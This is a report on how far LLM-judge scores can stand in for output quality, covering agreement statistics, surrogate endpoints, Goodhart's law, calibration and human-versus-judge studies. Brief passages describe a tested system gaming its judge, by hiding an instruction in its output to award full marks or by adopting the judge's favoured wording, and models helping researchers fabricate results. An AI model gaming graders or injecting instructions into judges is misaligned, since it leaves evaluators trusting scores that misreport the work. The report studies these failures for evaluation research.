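# How far model-graded scores can stand in for the outputs they judge, and how human reading checks them

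## What a judge's score measures and how it can differ from the output

People who build and test AI systems often have one language model score the work of another. They give the scoring model instructions and an answer, report or piece of code that the other system produced, and it returns a verdict or a number. Most papers call the scoring model an LLM (large language model) judge, or just a *judge*. Evaluators average its verdicts over many tasks and publish the result as a measure of how good the system is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes this as the dominant way of evaluating language models.

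A judge's score is different from the quality of the work, and this report uses fixed terms to distinguish them. The *output* is what a system produced that someone will use, such as a text, a code change, or the final state of a task. The *transcript* is the full record of the system's attempt, including its steps and its calls to outside tools. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking system that finishes by writing "Your flight has been booked". That sentence is part of the transcript, while the output is the reservation in the database, if there is one. The *target* is the quality of the output that the evaluation is meant to measure, and a *proxy* is any easier measurement that evaluators use in its place. A *grader* is anything that assigns a score automatically, including judges, test suites, and rules that match an answer against a key. A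 *rubric* is the written set of criteria by which a judge or a person scores.

### Why evaluators use judges

Model judges are cheap and fast. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three low-priced judges for 5,003 verdicts each, with every verdict covering one output and one criterion. The runs cost roughly $2, $4 and $20 and took between 14 minutes and an hour and three quarters. In *Beyond Consensus*, by Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), people labelled about 5,060 comments that five language models had written on faulty student programs. The labelling took an estimated 200 person-hours, or five weeks of one person's work. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough.

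The other reason is that many tasks have no answer key. A matching rule can check a company's third-quarter revenue, and a test suite can check a piece of code, but a research report can be good in many ways. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and that the material it draws on keeps changing. Reading such reports is also slow. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call human assessment prohibitively expensive for the reports in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, most of which run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). So evaluators accept what Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, call "an imperfect proxy for human judgment".

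### From one output to a results table

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes a task from a benchmark of legal work. The system under test gets eight documents about a vendor, including a draft contract, a procurement policy and some internal emails, and must write a due diligence memo for the committee deciding on the purchase. The hand-written rubric has 73 criteria, one of which requires the executive summary to state the total contract value of $43.2 million.

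If the memo meets all 73 criteria but misreads a liability clause that none of them mentions, a judge working from the rubric will give it full marks. Evaluators who can't write such a long rubric by hand for every task increasingly have a model write it. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested how much a model-written rubric leaves out. On four tasks, their method generated a large pool of candidate criteria that covered 87.6% of what the senior experts who wrote the reference rubrics had asked for. When the method had to pick its best 60 criteria without seeing the reference, coverage fell to 34.9%. The exact figures deserve little weight, because four tasks is very few and a language model decided which criteria matched, with no person checking its decisions. The result is still worrying, because a rubric of practical length left out most of what the experts wanted checked.

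Shortening the rubric to a few broad headings such as "accuracy" or "depth" doesn't solve this, because the judge then chooses what to look at. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, warns that judges with such headings may miss logical leaps, misreadings of the subject and small inaccuracies. Liu and colleagues report that judges comparing research reports without the task's own rubric often picked unsuitable qualities to assess.

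A judge can also misapply a criterion that is in the rubric. It might see a contract value in the executive summary and mark the criterion as met even though the figure given, $34.2 million, is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three judges a checklist for marking students' chemistry answers, and the judges matched the teaching assistants' marks on 76 to 79% of the verdicts. Some of the teaching assistants' marks may be mistaken, but the judges disagreed with more than a fifth of them even though the checklist included all the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, treats faults in writing a rubric and biases in applying it as separate problems. They need separate repairs, because a stronger judge still won't add a missing criterion, and a careless judge can misread a figure however many criteria the rubric has.

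*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks from daily life and work, calculates scores in a typical way. The judge marks each criterion 1 or 0. A report's score is the total weight of the criteria it met divided by the total weight of all its criteria, and the system's score is the average over tasks. With equal weights, a memo that meets 66 of its 73 criteria scores 90%, whether the seven misses are all matters of layout or include the contract value. Unequal weights help distinguish these cases if the people who set them knew what the memo's reader would need.

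The recipe doesn't help with the average over tasks. A system that scores 90% over a hundred tasks may have written a hundred reports that each lack a tenth of what they should contain, or ninety perfect reports and ten worthless ones. Someone deciding whether to rely on the system would want to know which. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for every item because many faults in a test can't be diagnosed from the aggregate score.

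### Agreement, kappa and correlation

Researchers test how far a judge can be trusted by comparing its verdicts with those of people who scored the same outputs. For pass/fail scoring, the *false-pass rate* is the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts, and the *false-fail rate* is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Statistically oriented papers often report specificity, which is one minus the false-pass rate, and sensitivity, which is one minus the false-fail rate.

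The simplest summary is *raw agreement*, the share of outputs on which judge and person give the same verdict. It can be high even when the judge is nearly useless. Jain and colleagues tested 14 language models as judges of comments on student programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy barely reflected this because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. The table below applies rates close to those to 1,000 imaginary outputs.

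| | Readers: good | Readers: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 888 | 57 | 945 |
| Judge: fail | 37 | 18 | 55 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The judge and the readers agree on 888 + 18 = 906 outputs, a raw agreement of 90.6%. A judge that passed every output would agree with the readers on 92.5%.

*Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

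kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned passes and fails at their usual rates, regardless of the outputs. Here both would say "pass" 0.945 × 0.925 = 87.4% of the time and both would say "fail" 0.055 × 0.075 = 0.4% of the time, for a total of 87.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.906 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.23. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that passes everything gets 0. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, which counts values above 0.8 as strong agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate.

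Kappa can also mislead when almost every output belongs to one class, because chance agreement is then close to 1 and a handful of disagreements can lower kappa sharply. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding systems overstep their permissions, compared a judge with human annotators on several kinds of violation. The judge's kappa was 0.85 for improper file reading and slightly below zero on two other measures, even though raw agreement stayed high, largely because some kinds of violation hardly ever occurred. A low kappa on such data may mean that the judge misses the rare bad cases, or that there were too few of them to tell. Counting the bad cases and the judge's misses distinguishes the two. In the table above, the judge passed 57 of the 75 bad outputs, so the low kappa reflects a real failure to catch them.

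Raw agreement and kappa are also hard to compare when they are calculated from different sets of verdicts. On MT-Bench, a test in which people and judges choose the better of two chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues report that the best of 21 judges by kappa had a kappa of 0.51 and 85% raw agreement. If two verdicts were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the gap between 0.70 and 0.51 probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out and the kappa seems to include. Agreement also depends on which human verdicts the judge is compared with. A review of medical uses, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51%.

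When judges give numbers instead of verdicts, researchers often report a *correlation*, which measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the readers' scores. Correlation doesn't detect a constant difference between them. If a judge gives every essay exactly one point more than the readers do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs even though every score is one point too high. That may be harmless for ranking essays, but not for deciding which ones pass. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore report the average offset separately. On six of their seven panels with graded scales, all three LLM judges scored lower on average than people did.

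A judge's scores can be repeatable without being accurate, because the judge can make the same mistake every time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for a dental hygiene coach, mentions earlier work in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

### The gap, and why it differs between systems

The quantity that matters for a results table is the *gap*: the average judge score minus the average that competent readers would give the same outputs. With pass/fail scoring it follows exactly from the two error rates. The judge passes the good outputs it doesn't wrongly reject, plus the bad ones it wrongly accepts:

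judge's pass rate = true pass rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true pass rate) × false-pass rate

Subtracting the true pass rate from both sides leaves the identity, which Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses to study judges of mathematics answers:

**gap = (1 − true pass rate) × false-pass rate − true pass rate × false-fail rate**

A judge with a false-pass rate of 20% and a false-fail rate of 10% gives a score of 55% to a system that is right 50% of the time, with 45 points from good outputs and 10 from bad ones. It gives 34% to a system that is right 20% of the time, with 18 points from good outputs and 16 from bad ones. The judge adds 5 points to the better system and 14 to the worse one, which has more bad outputs to pass by mistake, so the measured difference is 21 points instead of 30.

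The judge's errors multiply every true difference, anywhere on the scale, by one minus the sum of the two error rates, here a factor of 0.7. With the rates in the table above, 76% and 4%, the factor is 0.2, and the same 30 points would appear as 6. Published leaderboards often separate systems by less than 6 points.

The gap can also be negative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overrates systems below a certain true pass rate and underrates those above it. This crossover equals the false-pass rate divided by the sum of the false-pass and false-fail rates. For the judge with rates of 20% and 10%, it is 67%, and a system that is right 90% of the time scores only 83%. A small gap means the average score is close to the true pass rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge is right about any single output.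 At the crossover, the gap is zero because the two kinds of mistake cancel, though the judge still makes both at its full rates. The judge in the table reports a pass rate of 94.5% against a true 92.5%, a gap of 2 points, but passes three quarters of the bad work.

All this assumes that the judge is equally likely to pass a wrong output from either system, and equally likely to fail a correct one. If so, and if those two error rates add up to less than 100%, its scores still rank the systems correctly. But the weaker system's mistakes may be more plausible. If the judge passes 50% of them instead of 20%, that system's score rises from 34% to 58%, and it scores higher than the better one.

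Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where judges' scores reversed the true ranking of two models. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology exam questions. By the answer key, Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points, but the raw scores of both judges put it behind, by 12.7 and 11.5 points, because the judges underrated Gemma and overrated Qwen. Evaluators can correct a score once people have labelled a sample of outputs, but in this case a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models made the result worse. It put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other.

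## Theory: when a proxy can replace the thing it measures

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers faced this problem decades before anyone used language models as judges. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often measure something they can observe sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour, and call it a *surrogate endpoint*. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome that matters.

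Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true outcome. The surrogate has to carry some information about the outcome, and once it is known, the treatment must carry no more:

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

In words, two patients with the same surrogate reading have the same prospects whichever treatment they received. If that holds, the outcomes under a treatment are

P(Y | Z) = Σ P(Y | S = s) × P(S = s | Z), summed over all readings s.

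The treatment appears on the right-hand side only in the last factor, so it can change the outcome only by changing the surrogate readings. So two treatments that produce the same readings must produce the same outcomes.

A correlation between S and Y is much weaker than this, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed. Doctors knew that patients with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The trial took patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by a drug and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Its 1991 report covered two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

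The drugs reduced the surrogate, extra heartbeats, as intended, but the death rate more than doubled. The original correlation was real, but the drugs also affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats didn't capture, probably by provoking fatal rhythms in damaged hearts. A patient with few extra beats on the drug was therefore more likely to die than one with equally few extra beats off it, so P(Y | S, Z) depended on Z.

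### The same criterion applied to judges

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) apply this reasoning to language models. The choice of system is the treatment, the judge's score is the surrogate, and the target is the outcome. The drugs were meant to prolong life by acting on the heartbeat, whereas a judge's score has no effect on the output. The score and a reader's rating are two measurements of the same text. Prentice's criterion still makes sense here. It requires that, among outputs with the same score, the share of good ones does not depend on which system wrote them.

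A constant error, like the extra point on every essay, doesn't change the ranking, as Wahi (2026) also notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The error can change the ranking when its size depends on which system is being graded.

Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 55%. The judge wrongly fails 10% of the good outputs of each. It passes 10% of A's bad outputs but 30% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are better written. Out of 100 outputs from each:

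| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 60 | 55 |
| Good outputs the judge passes | 54 | 49.5 |
| Bad outputs the judge passes | 4 | 13.5 |
| Judge's pass rate | 58% | 63% |
| Share of passed outputs that are good | 93% | 79% |

B scores 5 points higher even though it is 5 points worse. The last row shows the violation of Prentice's criterion, since a pass is weaker evidence that the output is good when B wrote it. The order flips once the judge passes more than about 19% of B's bad outputs, well below the 30% in this example.

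Testing on more tasks doesn't help, because the scores only converge more closely on 58 and 63. Similarly, when Landesberg and Narayan computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores, none of the intervals from 50 repetitions contained the true value. They also stress that the problem can arise even when both systems get identical tasks, if the systems write differently and the difference affects the judge's scores. Fiedler's reversed ranking of two models on the same biology questions looks like an example.

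A judge's scores can correlate moderately with reference scores even if the judge is poor at picking the best answer to a prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people question anonymous chatbots, with four answers to each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all answers, but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores lay between prompts, because some prompts tend to get better answers than others. A judge can detect that difference without being able to tell which of four answers is best. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Much of the loss came from ties, as the judge gave two answers to the same prompt the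 same score about two thirds of the time. Landesberg used the reference scores supplied with the data set, so this is not a direct test against human readers.

### Goodhart's law

So far the evaluator has only read the scores. People often also act on them, by training a system, choosing among its outputs or revising its prompts to raise the score. This report calls all of these *optimisation*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy.

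*Regressional* Goodhart requires only noise. If a judge's score equals true quality plus a random error, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts written by a system, that draft is probably better than most, but it probably also got a lucky error. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a draft that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point above average in true quality. The system at the top of a leaderboard has usually had some of this luck too. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that this is also the easiest kind of Goodhart to tolerate, because Bayesian estimation can discount the expected luck.

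*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the old relationship between the proxy and what it measures no longer holds. Suppose ordinary research reports cite between five and thirty sources, the better ones cite more, and a judge has come to reward citations. A system optimised against that judge for long enough may produce reports with three hundred citations, most of them irrelevant. Nobody would have found the problem by checking the judge on ordinary reports, because its scores on those were fine.

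*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but making answers longer doesn't make them more informative. Wahi reports that a revised prompt in a production system adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for the system's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is one incident and not a controlled experiment, but the rise does not seem to reflect an improvement in the work.

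*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. If a company knows that a customer will choose between products by judge score, it can tune its product to that judge or hide an instruction in the output for the judge to award full marks. The second party may also be the system being tested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this variant out of its experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

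El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how often very large errors occur. Optimising against a judge that is usually about right but in rare cases very wrong is therefore dangerous, because selecting for high scores also selects for outputs that the judge badly overrates.

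Wahi works through a small example that can be checked by hand. A system has five possible outputs. The judge scores the three common ones roughly correctly. It greatly overrates the other two, which together make up 4% of what the system writes, giving them 0.92 and 1.00 when their true quality is 0.4 and 0.1. The system writes several drafts and the judge picks the one it scores highest. Wahi's figures imply these averages:

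| Drafts per task | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

With a single draft, the judge's average score is almost exactly right, so a check at that stage would find no problem. Choosing among eight drafts by score improves the result. Choosing among a hundred selects overrated drafts instead of good ones, and the result is worse than with no selection, even though the score keeps rising as the number of drafts grows.

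### When a calibrated judge can stand in for the target

Landesberg and Narayan allow for errors in the judge's scores. They have the judge score every output, obtain expensive labels for a small sample, and learn from that sample what label to expect for a given score. This expected label is f(S, X), where S is the score and X covers the task and can include other recorded features, such as the answer's length. They estimate a system's quality by averaging f over its outputs.

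The central condition, which they call *mean transport*, is that for each system under evaluation

average of (Y − f(S, X)) = 0.

This condition is weaker than Prentice's criterion. It allows the calibrated score to be too high for some outputs and too low for others, as long as the errors cancel over the system's whole output. It therefore supports only claims about averages. A system can meet it even if the score overrates its medical answers and underrates its legal ones.

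Systems A and B show how calibration can go wrong. Suppose people label only A's outputs and find that 93% of those the judge passed are good, as are 14% of those it failed. Calibrating with these rates gives A a score of 60%, which is correct. The judge passed 63% of B's outputs and failed 37%, so the same rates give B a score of 0.63 × 93% + 0.37 × 14%, or about 64%, when the truth is 55%. Calibration has corrected A's score but still wrongly ranks B above A. People would have to label some of B's outputs to discover the error, and those labels would average 9 points below B's calibrated score.

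Landesberg and Narayan propose labeling between 50 and 200 outputs from each new system and testing whether the average of Y − f(S, X) differs from zero. If it does, evaluators should recalibrate on that system's outputs or decline to report an absolute score. When the sample is small, passing this test is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, 50 labels estimate the average only to within about 0.055 in either direction, and many comparisons between systems depend on smaller differences than that.

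The choice of which outputs to label must also meet two conditions. It may depend on what evaluators have recorded about the outputs, including their scores, but not on their quality beyond that. Every kind of output the calibration will apply to must also have some chance of being labelled. A team that labels only the outputs users complained about breaks both conditions. If a new system's scores fall outside the range of the labelled sample, there are no labels to calibrate them against, and Landesberg and Narayan advise against absolute claims once this affects more than about 5% of outputs.

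Finally, the expensive labels must themselves match, on average, what the evaluators ultimately care about. Landesberg and Narayan call this the *bridge assumption* and leave it to expert judgement. No statistical procedure on the labels can test it.

The experiment used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. A calibration learned on one configuration of a Llama model passed the test for three others, namely a rerun of the same model, the same model with a different prompt, and a larger model. It failed for a configuration instructed to be unhelpful, whose outputs it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is encouraging, but the "expensive labels" came from GPT-5, not from people, so it shows only that a cheaper judge can be calibrated to a more expensive one. The experiment did not test the bridge assumption that the more expensive judge agrees with competent readers.

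Mean transport in effect requires a given score to mean the same thing for every system, whereas the correction method of Lee and colleagues assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. These two conditions usually can't both hold. Suppose a judge passes 20% of bad outputs and fails 10% of good ones, whichever system wrote them. If half of a system's outputs are good, 82% of those the judge passes are good. If only a fifth are good, the figure is 53%, so a pass means much less even though the error rates are the same. Landesberg and Narayan tested this with pairs of answers in which the first was better about half the time. When they calibrated on samples where that share was 30% or 70%, the estimates from their own method were off by 0.14 in one direction or the other, while a correction based on constant error rates stayed close to the truth. Evaluators therefore need some idea of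 which condition is likely to hold before they choose a correction.

### Whether judge and reader rate the same quality

Some researchers object to validating judges by agreement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), by Chehbouni and colleagues, applies measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with measuring abstract things such as democracy, to four common assumptions behind the use of judges. *LLJ Cards* (2026), which draws on the same tradition, calls a measurement valid when its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in terms of the concept they are supposed to capture. Agreement doesn't establish validity, because two raters can give the same verdicts while attending to different things.

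A judge that responds to fluency can agree closely with readers who rate correctness, as long as the fluent answers are mostly the correct ones. On an ordinary system's outputs, the two may agree 90% of the time and reach a high kappa. If another system writes fluent nonsense, the readers' ratings will collapse while the judge's stay high. This failure couldn't be predicted from the agreement figure, and a larger validation sample from the first system would only have made that figure more precise. Fluency fails as a proxy here in the same way the heartbeat did in the arrhythmia example.

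The reply I find in Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, is to stop asking the judge to replace anybody.

Kim accepts that high agreement can't show that judge and reader rate the same construct. Her design estimates the average human rating. The judge scores every output, people rate a random sample, and the judge's scores are used only to predict the missing human ratings. Because the investigator sets each output's chance of selection, the sample can correct the predictions, and the estimated average stays valid even when the judge predicts badly. A judge that responds to fluency makes the estimate less precise, so people have to read more outputs, but it doesn't bias the result.

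This answers the objection only for estimating the average human rating of a system whose outputs people have sampled. It doesn't justify trusting the judge's verdict on a single output or reusing an earlier validation on a new system. Kim also assumes that the human ratings are the gold standard for some well-defined construct, which restates the bridge assumption. If the human readers also reward fluency, her estimate will reproduce their error.

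Even as a predictor, a judge may be good for one quality and poor for another, and a single overall agreement figure would hide the difference. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, cited by Kim, the weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication.

### Why the size of the gap is an empirical question

All of these results are conditional. The ranking is preserved if the error rates are equal, and the calibrated score is right if the average error is zero. The results don't provide the error rates of a particular judge on a particular system's outputs.

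There are general bounds on the gap, but they tend to be too loose to use. The identity that Zhou uses implies that the gap can't exceed the share of bad outputs, which is the very thing the evaluator is trying to find out. Wahi gives a bound on how much optimisation can change the gap:

change in gap ≤ M × √(d / 2)

Here M is the width of the range of the judge's errors, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised system's outputs have moved from the original distribution. For the best of eight drafts, d is at most 1.20. In the example with five outputs, the judge's errors run from −0.1 to +0.9, so M is 1 and the bound allows a change of 0.78. The actual change is about 0.10. If we know only that scores and true quality both lie between 0 and 1, M could be as large as 2, in which case the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing.

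A tighter bound would need a smaller M, and justifying a smaller M requires knowing how wrong the judge can be on the outputs in question. Wahi calls estimating such limits for a real evaluator a separate empirical problem. To estimate them, people have to read the outputs and compare their own verdicts with the judge's.

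## Agreement studies: judges and people scoring the same outputs

Researchers compare a judge with human readers by having both score the same sample of outputs without seeing each other's scores. Careful researchers also hide which system wrote each output, since readers may otherwise base their scores on the system's name. When several people read each output, researchers usually treat their majority verdict or average score as the correct answer. The measured agreement depends heavily on which outputs are sampled, who reads them and how the rubric is worded.

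The best-known result comes from a 2023 paper by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers to general questions. On MT-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4 made the same choice as a person 85% of the time, while two people made the same choice 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, and with ties included they fall to 66% and 63%. Evaluators still cite "over 80% agreement" to justify using model judges, but the finding concerns preferences in general chat. A person asked for a preference can choose the more pleasant of two wrong answers, and a judge that makes the same choice counts as agreeing.

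### A strong case for the judge

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether language models help researchers cheat. It sent 16 models 1,350 requests, most of which asked for something dishonest, such as inventing the results of an unfinished experiment. A judge decided whether the model had helped or refused in each response. Three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, of which 997 were usable. The main judge, GPT-5.5, matched the majority label on 90.8% of them. Pairs of human readers agreed with each other on 90.5% to 93.2%, so the judge agreed with the readers about as often as another reader might have.

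The task suited a judge because most responses were at most 400 tokens long, the question had two possible answers, and the text contained everything needed to answer it.

The kappa of 0.857 that Meguimtsop and colleagues report is probably too high. Together with 90.8% agreement, it implies a chance agreement of about 36%, but two raters who use two labels at similar rates would agree by chance at least half the time. The calculation probably pooled the dishonest requests with harmless ones, which have their own pair of labels. The judge is told which kind of request it is marking, so it can't confuse the two pairs, but the extra labels lower the chance agreement and raise kappa. On the dishonest requests alone, the published figures give 88.7% agreement. If about half of those responses were refusals, as in the full data set, kappa is about 0.77, which is still good agreement but clearly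 lower than the published value.

The judge also did much worse on one group of requests than the overall figure indicates. Each dishonest request came in four versions. People wrote a "Most Overt" version, which states the problem openly, and a "Covert" version, which hints at the same goal in ordinary research language. A language model then rewrote these as "Overt" and "Most Covert" requests, which sound more natural and ask directly for a piece of work. "Benign" requests ask for honest help in the same situation. The first column of figures below is the average agreement between two readers, calculated from the share of unanimous verdicts.

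| Version of the request | Two readers agree | GPT-5.5 agrees with the readers' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Most Overt | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Overt | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Covert | 84.8% | 77.7% |
| Most Covert | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Benign | 98.7% | 99.0% |

Agreement is lowest for the two versions that people wrote, rather than falling steadily as the dishonesty becomes harder to see. The wording of the requests may explain why. A Most Covert request might ask for the last row of a results table, at a point the experiment never reached, so the marker only has to check whether the response contains the invented row. A Covert request might ask how to write up an unfinished experiment without weakening the paper's story. A response to that can mix honest advice with some help in hiding the problem, and the marker has to decide whether the mix counts as assisting.

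On the Covert requests, the judge fell clearly short of the readers' own standard. The benchmark's 45.4% refusal rate for these requests is based on the judge's scores. Meguimtsop and colleagues give the number of disagreements but not their direction, so the rate could be about right if mistakes in the two directions cancelled out, or off by about 22 points if they all went the same way.

A second judge wouldn't have revealed the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with GPT-5.5 on 92.4% of all Covert responses, yet in the human-labelled sample each judge matched the readers' majority only about 77% of the time. If the judges had disagreed with the readers independently, they would have agreed with each other on only about 65% of responses, so they evidently disagreed with the readers on mostly the same ones. This limits what a panel of judges can achieve. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic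 AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a neuroimaging research system and used a majority vote of three judges to decide whether cited evidence supported a claim. A vote like this removes only the mistakes that one judge makes alone.

### Graders of expert work

Agreement is lower when the output is a piece of professional work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) consists of tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. OpenAI also trained an automated grader to make these comparisons. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

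The grader contradicts an expert on about a third of the comparisons, so its verdict on a single piece of work is weak evidence, even though its agreement rate is only five points below an expert's. An average over many tasks could be accurate if the errors cancel, but the agreement figure doesn't show whether they do. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental service and said it wasn't reliable enough to replace the experts.

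In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a judge checks answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. The judge's macro F1 was 0.71. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies the criteria an answer meets and those it misses. Physicians' verdicts varied enough that the judge scored above the average physician in five of the seven subject areas.

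This supports using the judge in place of one randomly chosen physician to check these criteria. The comparison can't show whether the criteria cover what a patient needed to hear, because the judge and the physicians worked from the same list.

### Where judges and readers part

The largest disagreement among these studies comes from a Polish law exam. Candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, must write a legal judgment on a set of facts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three language models take the exam under the same time limits as people. The official examining committee marked the results, and so did a model judge, GPT-4o, using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis of the case.

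| Model that wrote the judgment | Substance, committee (of 90) | Substance, judge (of 90) | Language, committee (of 10) | Language, judge (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

The pass mark was 50 out of 100. The judge scored all three models comfortably above it, while the committee scored all three below it. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave each text 0 out of 30 and the judge gave each 28. The committee had found citations of articles that don't exist and real provisions applied to the wrong point. The judge and committee gave similar marks for language on two of the three texts.

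The judge also barely distinguished good work from bad, as we would expect from a judge that accepts most of what it reads. Its totals ranged from 85 to 90, while the committee's ranged from 8 to 37. The gap was therefore largest for the worst text, at 77 points, and smallest for the best, at 51.

Three texts and one judge from 2024 are too few to estimate how often this happens, and a newer judge might do much better. The committee marked these texts after the human candidates' exam was over, so it probably knew that models had written them and may have been stricter as a result. That could hardly explain a difference of 28 points out of 30 on legal provisions, where the errors were checkable. Karp and colleagues report that the committee thought the texts looked sound at first and found the faults on closer reading, so hurried human readers might well have agreed with the judge.

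Agreement can vary just as much between the qualities that a single rubric covers. In *When Large Language Models Are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2026), mentioned earlier, Aakriti Kumar and colleagues had experts, crowd workers and language models rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects.

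A judge's low kappa on some aspect, such as 0.17, sometimes means that the rubric needs rewriting, and replacing the judge wouldn't help. The experts also agreed less with each other on some aspects than on others, particularly where the definition was vague. Comparing the judge's kappa with the experts' own agreement on each aspect helps to tell whether the problem is the rubric or the judge. Across the aspects, the models came closer to the experts than the crowd workers did.

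### Judges that agree with themselves

Developers sometimes test a judge by running it several times on the same output. This needs no human readers, but it doesn't measure accuracy. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models that can run on a personal computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen.

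Disagreement among the readers can't explain this, since the correlation between two readers' scores averaged 0.967. That is unusually high for scores on a 100-point scale, perhaps because many of the answers were plainly bad. They came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards.

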